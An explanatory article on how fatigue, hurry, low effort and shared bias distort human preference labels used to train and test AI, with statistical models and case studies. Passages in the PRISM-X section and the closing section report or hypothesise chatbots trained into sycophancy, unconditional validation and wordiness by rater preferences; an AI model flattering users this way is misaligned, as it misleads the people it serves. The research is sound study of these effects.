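# Fatigue, inconsistency and quick judgement in human labels for AI

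## How human labels are collected and used in AI

Human labels are judgements that people record about text, images or AI outputs, and that developers use to train and test AI. The people who make them are raters, also called annotators, labellers or evaluators. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides the work into labelling, such as naming the species of a plant in a photo; evaluation, such as scoring an essay against a rubric or choosing the better of two AI answers; and production, such as captioning a video. Developers rely on evaluation to shape how chatbots respond.

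Raters usually judge each item quickly, alone and once. They get tired, answer the same question differently on different days, disagree with their colleagues, and judge by appearances when checking would take too long. Developers often treat their labels as correct anyway. The harm this does depends on the kind of error and on how the developer uses the label.

### From the rater's screen to the model

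*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is old but remains one of the fullest public accounts of how labels are collected. It describes the work of about 40 contractors who helped OpenAI build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A contractor read a prompt, often one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's trial interface, and ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. Each ranking splits into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Each pair is a preference comparison, a record that this person put one answer above the other for this prompt. The contractor had usually not written the prompt and had to guess what its author wanted.

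Other projects show the rater two answers side by side. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback, collects some of the screens. On an early one from Anthropic, raters marked an eight-point scale from A far better to B far better, with no option for a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has a tie button. Developers usually reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training, so the record no longer shows how certain the rater was. The winner may also be a bad answer, because when both are wrong, the less wrong one wins.

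Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score predicting how people would rate it. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model therefore applied whatever it had learned from the raters, good or bad, to answers that no rater had read. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that the most common way of doing so keeps the same statistical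 model of the rater.

In testing, raters compare the answers of two finished systems on new prompts, and the developer counts the wins. OpenAI mainly evaluated InstructGPT this way, and Arena runs similar comparisons with the public. Liu and colleagues point out that training and arena-style testing both use paired comparisons. Such a test can't reveal a bias that its raters share with the people who supplied the training data. For example, if both groups favour longer answers regardless of content, the reward model learns to favour length, the chatbot becomes wordier, and the raters in the test prefer it.

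### Why most items get one label

A one-shot label is a judgement that one rater gives in a single short pass, without discussion, a second look or later revision. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, citing cost. PRISM, a large dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, has one participant per conversation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets keep separate labels from several raters for each item. In AI evaluation more broadly, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that one to five raters per item is usual.

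In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 raters judged 100 items in each of two datasets and took just under a minute per item on average. Going back to explain their reasoning took another four and a half to five minutes. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 to $70,000 with one label each, and three times that with three. Commercial contracts cost more. Lambert describes one of about $500,000 as small and warns buyers to expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

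Statistical theory also favours single labels under some conditions. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, with a fixed budget of noisy labels, the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate is to collect one label each on more examples. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2018) reached a similar result for training when the raters are good enough. Tests also need many items. If raters prefer one chatbot to another 56% of the time, a test needs about 731 judgements to detect the difference, by the rule in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) (2.63 divided by the square of 0.06, the margin above one half).

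Collecting one label per item relies on raters' errors cancelling out. Occasional mistakes have little effect on a total over thousands of items, but errors that raters repeatedly make in the same direction do not cancel. A single label also hides where raters would have disagreed, which is sometimes what the developer wants to know. Korn and Welty simulated thousands of ways to split a labelling budget. They found that labelling more items helped more than adding raters when the aim was to match the majority verdict, but capturing the range of opinion took more raters per item, often over ten.

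### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that the labeler picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of two points gives 88% and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The true scores are unknown, so training searches for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. With one-shot labels, each pair comes with a single choice rather than a tally such as 73 votes out of 100, so the reward model estimates the odds by pooling similar pairs.

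According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the whole procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task validly captures it, and that combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The usual way of fitting the formula also treats each choice as independent of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that preferences must not be circular and must fit on a single scale, and says that practice often violates the assumptions. OpenAI found early on that the pairs from one contractor's ranking were too closely related to treat as independent. When the team shuffled them in as separate data points, the reward model overfitted, so the team had to feed in each ranking as a unit.

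Defenders of the formula don't take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation and doesn't claim that human values really are single numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that it works reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear gap in quality plausibly meet these conditions. But developers like to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training. Two answers from one model can be very similar, so close calls may make up a fair share of the data.

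The same 73% could arise in different ways. Suppose 100 people compare A and B once each, and 73 choose A. They might all lean towards A but waver, so that each would choose it about three times in four. Or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Or 46 might prefer A while the other 54 click at random and split evenly. The fitted gap is one point in every case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that when raters' preferences differ, choices between pairs do not reveal the mix of preferences, and that finding it requires rankings of three or more answers.

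One common method gives each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores. With a gap of one point, a rater whose β is 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, a rater at 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a rater at zero picks at random. Liu and colleagues note that the basic method uses one number per person in all contexts, though the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others. The number also stays the same as the rater tires during the day.

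### What goes into a single label

A more detailed account of the rater comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They treat judgement as measurement, with the mind as the instrument. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, sets out their terms. Level noise is the steady difference between strict and lenient judges. Pattern noise is a judge's particular response to particular cases. Occasion noise, which the book counts as part of pattern noise, comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. For a rater scoring an AI answer, that gives

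score = quality of the answer + shared error + rater's severity + rater's reaction to this item + occasion

| Part of the score | What enters there | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error (bias) | Shortcuts most raters take; appealing answers that are wrong; instructions that everyone misreads alike | Neither more raters nor repeat labels |
| Severity (level noise) | Strict and lenient raters | Averaging over raters |
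| Reaction to the item (pattern noise) | Differences in values, expertise or understanding of the criterion | Averaging over raters |
| Occasion (occasion noise) | Tiredness, hurry, mood | Averaging over raters, or asking the same rater again another day |

A single label doesn't show how much of the score comes from the rater's general severity and how much from the occasion on which they gave it. To measure the effect of the occasion, a developer has to show the same person the same item twice, and to measure severity, the developer needs several people to score the same items. Severity matters less when raters compare two answers, because a harsh rater marks down both and the difference between them stays the same. It has its full effect when raters score answers one at a time, as they often do for safety.

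Evidence from other fields suggests that differences in severity are not the largest part of the noise. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 grant reviews from four funders, found that disagreement was concentrated in pattern and occasion noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating at work relates to actual performance. Grant proposals and employees are very different from chatbot answers, but *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* also found non-trivial level and pattern noise in two test sets, enough to change the estimated performance of people and of ChatGPT.

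The last three parts of the sum are random error when they vary independently from label to label. Shared error pushes most raters in the same direction. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation that joins them: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If a developer averages n independent labels, the noise term shrinks and the bias term stays put:

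error of the average = bias² + noise²/n

If raters using a 100-point scale are on average 5 points too generous, and their scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20, one label has an expected squared error of 25 + 400 = 425. Averaging ten independent labels reduces the error to 65, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 29, but it can't fall below 25 because averaging doesn't remove the 5-point bias.

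When a judgement is either right or wrong, adding raters can make the majority label less accurate. If each rater has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 101 is almost always right. If the item is deceptive and each rater has a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. When nine in ten raters make the same mistake, they will mostly agree, and a developer who judges quality by agreement will class the item as high quality. Harvey and colleagues similarly argue that agreement is evidence of a measurement's reliability, meaning that it repeats, but that its validity, meaning that it is correct, needs separate evidence.

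Judges' errors can be partly shared. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine AI judges and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two. The same formula applies to people.

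Fatigue can cause both random error and error that raters share. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists decision fatigue and lapses of attention as sources of random error, which is right for a tired rater who clicks at random. But when a tired rater starts picking the longer answer, other tired raters may well be doing the same. If they are, the error is shared and averaging won't remove it.

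### Fast and slow judgement

Psychologists have long distinguished quick, effortless judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning, using names such as System 1 and System 2. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives a typical example. People choose one of two trays to draw a marble from, and win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, though the chance of drawing one is 9% there and 10% from the small tray. On the traditional account, the quick system produces the tempting answer, and only deliberation can produce the correct one.

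De Neys accepts that deliberation takes more time and effort, but finds no good reason to think that intuition can't produce certain answers. Early studies found that people who gave the supposedly deliberate answer took longer, and that time pressure made such answers rarer. Later replications often found small effects or none. In one meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation, limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by 3.1%. So a fast label isn't necessarily wrong, and many raters may get a problem right at first glance.

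Slow thinking can also go wrong. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors on probability problems, but their errors tended to be in the same direction. Their average answer was further from the correct one than that of the less reflective group, whose larger errors partly cancelled out.

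Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, used the distinction between fast and slow judgement in an influential criticism of how developers collect labels, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions about which outcome is better and train a model on the replies. Irving and Askell expect direct replies to reflect mainly fast judgement, whereas the developer wants fast and slow judgement combined. Raters may also lack the knowledge a question needs, or the capacity to work through it in a short time. Irving and Askell argue that there is still a right answer, which is the one the person would give after hearing about their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The label stands in for that answer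 and may differ from it in a consistent direction.

Irving and Askell doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason for doubt, which is that people often form a preference on the spot when a question is unfamiliar, and sometimes answer without having one. More time won't reveal a considered view if the rater has none. The objection is weaker for factual questions, which have a correct answer whatever the rater thinks. For these, the argument requires only that checking would change some labels, and experiments are needed to find out how many. Irving and Askell proposed having AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge.

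For questions of taste, *PRISM-X* (2026) comes closest to a test. Its researchers fine-tuned models on the preferences recorded in PRISM, and people judging blind consistently preferred the fine-tuned models. The training also amplified sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and relationship-seeking, traits that appeal at the moment of judging. The researchers suspect that such models serve people badly over months and years, but immediate preferences can't show whether they do.

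### Where people still label in 2026

Automatic checks have taken over much of the labelling work where software can verify the answer. A program can compare a maths answer with a key, run code against tests, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. It can also build preference pairs by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer.

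AI feedback has replaced much of the human feedback in RLHF. Many teams new to RLHF collect no human preferences at all, and Lambert says that nobody outside the leading labs knows the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes most of its improvement to the fewer than 500,000 pairs that people verified, a couple of percent of a final pool of tens of millions. Meanwhile, demand for human comparisons as a way to test models has grown into a business. Arena's annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of when it began selling evaluations to companies.

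People still rate the safety of AI responses, sometimes with many raters per item. DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, has ratings from 123 raters on 16 aspects of safety. In fields where a layperson can't judge, experts write and apply rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). Paid workers also increasingly write prompts and devise tasks hard enough to challenge the best models.

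Answer keys are a less visible kind of human label. If a person makes a mistake in the key to a maths test, a program that marks answers against it repeats the mistake every time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied errors unchanged from well-known tests, including the school-maths set GSM8K. Such errors matter less in training, where some of the noise can average out over many examples, than in a benchmark, which treats each label as the truth when it ranks models.

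Human labels are also used to check the AI judges that have replaced human raters. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses AI judges' scores to help estimate the average human preference from a small number of human labels. This works only if the human labels are consistent enough to serve as a target. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) set out to validate AI judges on 90 items, but found that its human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two leading AI models agreed with each other far more, at 0.60, but the human labels were too inconsistent to show whether the models were right. For the next version, the researchers plan to measure human agreement first and score AI judges only once that agreement is high enough.

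## Tiredness, time limits and low effort

A rater who gives poor labels late in the day may be tired, bored, short of time or not trying hard. It is difficult to tell which from the labels alone, but a developer who wants better labels needs to know, because a break helps a tired rater but not one whose time limit is too short.

### Four causes with similar symptoms

Falling vigilance means noticing less the longer a task continues. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They did worse after half an hour. If falling vigilance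 is causing errors, they should increase with time since the last break and drop after the next one.

A bored rater is still able to do the work but has stopped thinking about it. Repeating the previous answer takes no thought, so boredom is likely to produce long runs of the same label and written answers that start to sound alike. Switching tasks should help a bored rater about as much as resting, which is one way to tell boredom from tiredness.

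Time limits rush labelers as much on the first item of the day as on the last. They should do the most harm on items that take a long time to read.

Researchers call deliberate low effort "satisficing", which means doing the least that the client will accept. A satisficing rater works quickly from early on. Changing the pay or how closely someone inspects the work should affect the rater's effort, but a rest shouldn't.

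Many developers also include check items, which are questions with known answers, among the real ones. The table lists the expected signs of each cause.

| Cause | Speed | Runs of one label | Agreement with other raters | Check items | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Varies | Longer late in a session | Falls during a session | More failures late in a session | A break |
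| Boredom | Faster with repetition | Longer | Falls with repetition | Scattered failures | A different task |
| Forced hurry | Answers bunch near the limit | Little change | Low on long items all day | Failures on items that need careful reading | More time |
| Deliberate low effort | Fast from early on | Long, or random clicking | Low throughout | Passes on obvious items, failures on subtle ones | Better pay or closer inspection |

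In practice the patterns overlap. Speed is probably the least useful clue, because people also get faster as they learn a task. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite several studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In such work, time per label drops quickly at first and then levels off.

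### What guessing does to accuracy

The simplest way to describe the damage is to suppose that a rater attends to some items and guesses on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, do this for preference comparisons. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the rater considers the pair properly, and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive rater is right with probability a, the overall accuracy is

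accuracy = ηa + (1 − η)/2

A rater who is right 80% of the time when paying attention, and guesses between two labels otherwise, is right 77% of the time if they attend to nine items in ten and 65% if they attend to half. Inattention can raise accuracy on deceptive items. If attentive raters get such an item right only 40% of the time, a rater who attends half the time gets it right 45% of the time, because guesses are right 50% of the time.

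More labels can average such guesses out, but the developer has to pay for them. Guessing multiplies the margin above one half by η, the fraction of pairs raters attend to, so a test needs 1/η² times as many judgements. In the earlier example of a 56% preference, raters who attend to only 80% of pairs lower the recorded preference to 54.8% and raise the number of judgements needed from about 731 to about 1,140.

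Guessing also distorts the scores that a reward model learns, because it shrinks large gaps between answers by a greater proportion than small ones. A low reliability number β shrinks every gap in the same proportion. With η at 0.8, guessing shrinks a true gap of one point to about 0.78 and a gap of three to about 1.8. No learned gap can exceed about 2.2, because random guesses make even a far better answer lose one comparison in ten.

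Check items can be used to estimate η. If a yes-or-no item is so easy that every attentive rater gets it right, a rater passes it with probability (1 + η)/2. Someone who passes 90% of such items is attending about 80% of the time, and someone who passes 70% is attending only 40% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points for a rater who passes 90% of 30 check items.

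Inspecting ordinary labels is slower still. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels a company would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, it took 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under generous assumptions, because most pairs were close calls on which careful people also disagree. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert checking weekly would have to review a few hundred pairs per rater, and the company could pay the expert to do the labelling instead. The team prefers to show raters some pairs twice and check whether they answer the same way.

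Liu, Wang and colleagues keep η fixed, as the basic method does with β, though a rater's attention probably lapses most on long answers and late in a session. Inattentive raters also may not choose at random. If they pick the longer answer, the formula's second term should be (1 − η)g, where g is how often the longer answer is the better one. When g is below one half, these lapses do more harm than random guessing would.

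### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked a labelling project as the quality of the labels declined. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, sorted tweets into positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked separately through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Software logged the time of every label. The university paid the students by the hour, so they had no obvious financial reason to rush.

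The raters' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two raters picked the same one about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The biggest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally rated "excellent", and anyone who saw only that figure would have missed the decline. Agreement also fell from batch to batch in NaijaSenti, an earlier project on Nigerian languages, but the project didn't investigate why.

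The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row, with the average run rising from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Those two also produced more runs of five or more tweets from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling fastest. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were labelling with little thought.

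That may be right, but run length also depends on the mix of tweets. The finished dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A perfectly attentive rater who saw those tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. If one batch were 60% neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive, the same rater's average would be 1.9. The long runs are better evidence, particularly because all three students saw the same tweets and the runs grew mainly in two of them.

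The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but speed did not track quality. The students got much faster between the first and second batches while agreement held steady, and agreement fell sharply in the fifth batch, after their speed had levelled off. They also did not spend noticeably less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about. Filtering out fast labels would therefore have done little to improve this dataset.

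Agreement was higher when the three students labelled the same tweet close together in time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. In the first two batches, the labels for a tweet were spread over less than a day on average, and in the last batch over more than 20 days. The fifth batch coincided with the tests and deadlines at the end of a university quarter, and the last overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly, and that these similarities weaken when students work weeks apart.

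The early agreement may have been too high. The team describes the line between negative and neutral as ambiguous in Setswana political talk, which is often indirect or ironic, so three people working independently would be unlikely to reach 0.98 agreement. For each of 901 tweets, the students all gave their labels within the same minute, so they were working in step and may have talked. If so, part of the later decline only shows what happened when they started working alone.

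Abdulmumin and colleagues used two signs of difficulty to check whether the later batches were simply harder. Agreement was the same (0.757) whether or not language-detection software put Setswana first among its guesses, and it fell only from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest. These checks rule out long or mixed-language tweets as the cause of the decline, but not other difficulties, such as sarcasm. Räbiger and colleagues measured difficulty differently in an experiment where 44 students labelled tweets about a US presidential debate. They counted a tweet as difficult when people disagreed about it or took longer to label it, or when a model trained on a rater's other labels predicted its label with low confidence. Models trained on the easy tweets did up to 6% better, which suggests that those tweets had more reliable labels.

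Even alert raters would agree less on batches with more ironic political comment. Raters most often disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral (1,448 cases, compared with 420 for positive or neutral), and this disagreement became more frequent in the later batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that raters would agree more on the same tweets with a better schedule. Repeating some first-batch tweets in the last batch would have tested this directly.

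### Nine million crowd labels

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for the same kind of decline on a much larger scale and didn't find it. They analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's answers fitted. The busiest 1% of those describing pictures worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

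Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions and answers, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. The checkers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item. Work counted as accurate if a majority of other workers approved it, which could hide a shared mistake. But the team checked 1,000 of the majority verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2% of them.

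About 7% of the people describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions fell into the low-effort habit of using stock phrases that would fit almost any image. The phrases were true, so they passed the usual accuracy check.

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether workers satisfice, meaning they aim for the lowest quality that will get them paid. They gave 1,134 people check items and rejected work from anyone whose recent score fell below a threshold, set at 96% for some and 70% for others. Half could see their score. If workers were satisficing, those with the 70% threshold should have worked less carefully, but average scores were between 93% and 95% in all four groups. The weaker workers in the 96% groups didn't improve either. Of the 267 who had the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

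This kind of dropout can hide fatigue. Suppose 50 raters stay at 95% accuracy while another 50 tire and fall from 85% to 75%. The group's average starts at 90%. If 40 of the tiring raters quit along the way, the average among those still working rises to about 92%, although nobody has improved and the ten tiring raters who stayed have got worse. Hata and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by comparing each long-term worker's early work with their later work. But only 657 of 2,674 people describing pictures and 128 of 2,179 writing questions reached 100 tasks, and those whose work was getting worse may have quit before then.

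Hata and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of a person's total tasks completed, which may stretch over months. At the halfway point, one worker may be starting the day while another is in their fourth hour, so the plot would hardly show tiredness that builds up in a session and disappears overnight. Many sessions in this kind of work are also short. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) includes a survey of workers on three crowd platforms. Of the sessions they reported from longer-running studies, 96% lasted an hour or less, and nearly half lasted 15 minutes.

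Comparing two AI answers is more demanding than a four-second picture check. It can take a minute or more per pair, and the rater has to hold two long texts in mind and decide what makes one better. Accuracy on the picture checks stayed stable among people who could stop whenever they liked. This is good evidence against a general decline over months, but we can infer much less from it about the sixth hour of comparing legal advice. The three students in Pretoria had also committed to finishing, and their group was too small for steadier people to take over the work.

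### Breast screening

Labels for tweets and picture captions can rarely be checked against an outside source, but in breast screening, biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 vigilance studies in a medical database, and only four took place in real working conditions, so their own data from England are unusually valuable.

Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually going through a batch in the same order. If both tire towards the end, they will tend to miss the same cancers, and the second reading won't catch the first reader's mistakes. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a randomised trial in which the second reader took the batch in reverse. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, according to *Optimising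 breast cancer screening reading*, a later study based on it. Reversing the order made no difference to how many cancers the readers found.

The 2024 analysis of the trial's data suggests why. Across 360 readers, detection did not fall as readers worked through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers that meant over two hours of continuous work. They also got faster, averaging 74 seconds per case at the start and 55 by the 200th. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the end, because there were fewer false alarms. The pattern was the same whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so the later cases weren't just easier.

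The readers became more accurate even as they sped up and increasingly gave the easier answer, "no recall". Without the cancer records, the faster pace and the shift in answers would have looked like a clear case of decision fatigue, the idea that people choose the default option more often after making many decisions. Most preference data have no equivalent of a biopsy, so a developer who sees raters speed up and flag fewer answers can't tell whether they are becoming careless or more accurate.

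Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before flagging a case. The readers' ability hardly changed, but their threshold rose. A higher threshold can do harm in other settings. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by 5%. The Norwegian radiologists may have started from a point where being more cautious about recalls missed more cancers. They could also have put difficult cases aside for later, which would make comparing early and late cases unreliable.

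A shift in threshold could easily affect AI labelling. Someone deciding whether each answer is unsafe might flag fewer as the session goes on, without becoming worse at telling safe from unsafe. The same answer would then get a different label at nine o'clock and at eleven. Preference comparisons are less exposed to this shift, and also to differences in severity.

The trial's reassuring result is harder to apply to AI labelling than its design. The readers examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, care about finding cancer, and decide for themselves how long to look and when to rest. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks spotted as many simulated threats as those restricted to 20 minutes. But performance began to decline with time when images came quickly, which hints at what may happen when people can't set their own pace. If two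 raters label the same items in opposite orders, as in the trial, a developer can tell whether errors come from items appearing late or from items being hard. Tired raters are also less likely to make mistakes on the same items.

### Timers, pay and distressing material

Many people who label data for AI have little control over their pace. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, announced a survey of 160 American data workers. In the full report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of those who work to an estimated time per task said the estimate is often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. The sample is small, and the union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, are campaigning for better conditions. The survey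 also covered workers' opinions of the time limits and did not measure how accurate their labels were.

The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% got paid for that time. This undermines one explanation for the steady quality in Hata's data, that workers stop when they are tired, because someone who has waited unpaid has good reason to keep going once tasks arrive.

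Pay varies widely. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a 2025 *Guardian* report in which raters working on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic said that wages start at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that a Venezuelan woman in Colombia, interviewed by the news agency AFP, works for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task. At five cents, she would have to finish a task every 30 seconds to make $6 an hour, the rate that Hata's team aimed for a decade ago. If each task were a preference comparison that took her a full minute, she would make $3 an hour. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertises $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology.

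Paying raters by the task rewards speed whether or not they are tired, so it becomes hard to tell hurry from deliberate low effort. A rater who skims because careful reading would halve their income is choosing to skim, but the client set the pay terms that reward it.

Some of the material is also distressing. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of a Kenyan association of data labellers, told AFP about spending whole days looking at dead bodies and zooming in on wounds to outline them. He said people work up to 20 hours a day and develop anxiety, depression, and eye and back problems. In American lawsuits, workers have accused Scale AI of making them discuss suicide and murder with a chatbot without adequate safeguards. The company told AFP it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health support. These accounts are strong evidence about working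 conditions, but they don't show how the conditions affect the labels.

### Raters who use chatbots

The easiest way for labellers to save effort now is to have a chatbot do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, found that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. OpenAI has thousands of such contractors. Counting dismissals would understate how common the practice is, because it leaves out anyone who wasn't caught.

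A rater who uses a chatbot to choose labels may show none of the usual signs of low effort. A strong model passes most check items and doesn't tire, and there is no particular reason for it to give long runs of one label. If several raters paste the same pair into the same chatbot, they agree more often, and the developer mistakes something closer to one repeated machine opinion for several human opinions. Even different models can share many of their errors, as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

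On a factual question, the chatbot may well be more accurate than a hurried person, and the labels might improve. But the developer is paying for human judgement, often to find out where models go wrong, and labels from a similar model will tend to miss the mistakes that the two models share. Someone using those labels to validate an AI judge would then be measuring agreement between two models and reporting it as agreement with people.

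### Does stress change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress might not only make raters careless but also lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that spend longer on the user's feelings before turning to advice. RLHF would then train the chatbot to answer that way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence that it has happened.

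They use invented numbers to show how the mechanism could work. Suppose raters give one label in five under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. Their overall chance of choosing it then rises by three percentage points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits those choices exactly adds 0.12 to the validating answer's reward. In an idealised model of RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

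The three-point shift would be an error the raters share, so collecting more labels wouldn't remove it. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also be alike in other ways, which makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

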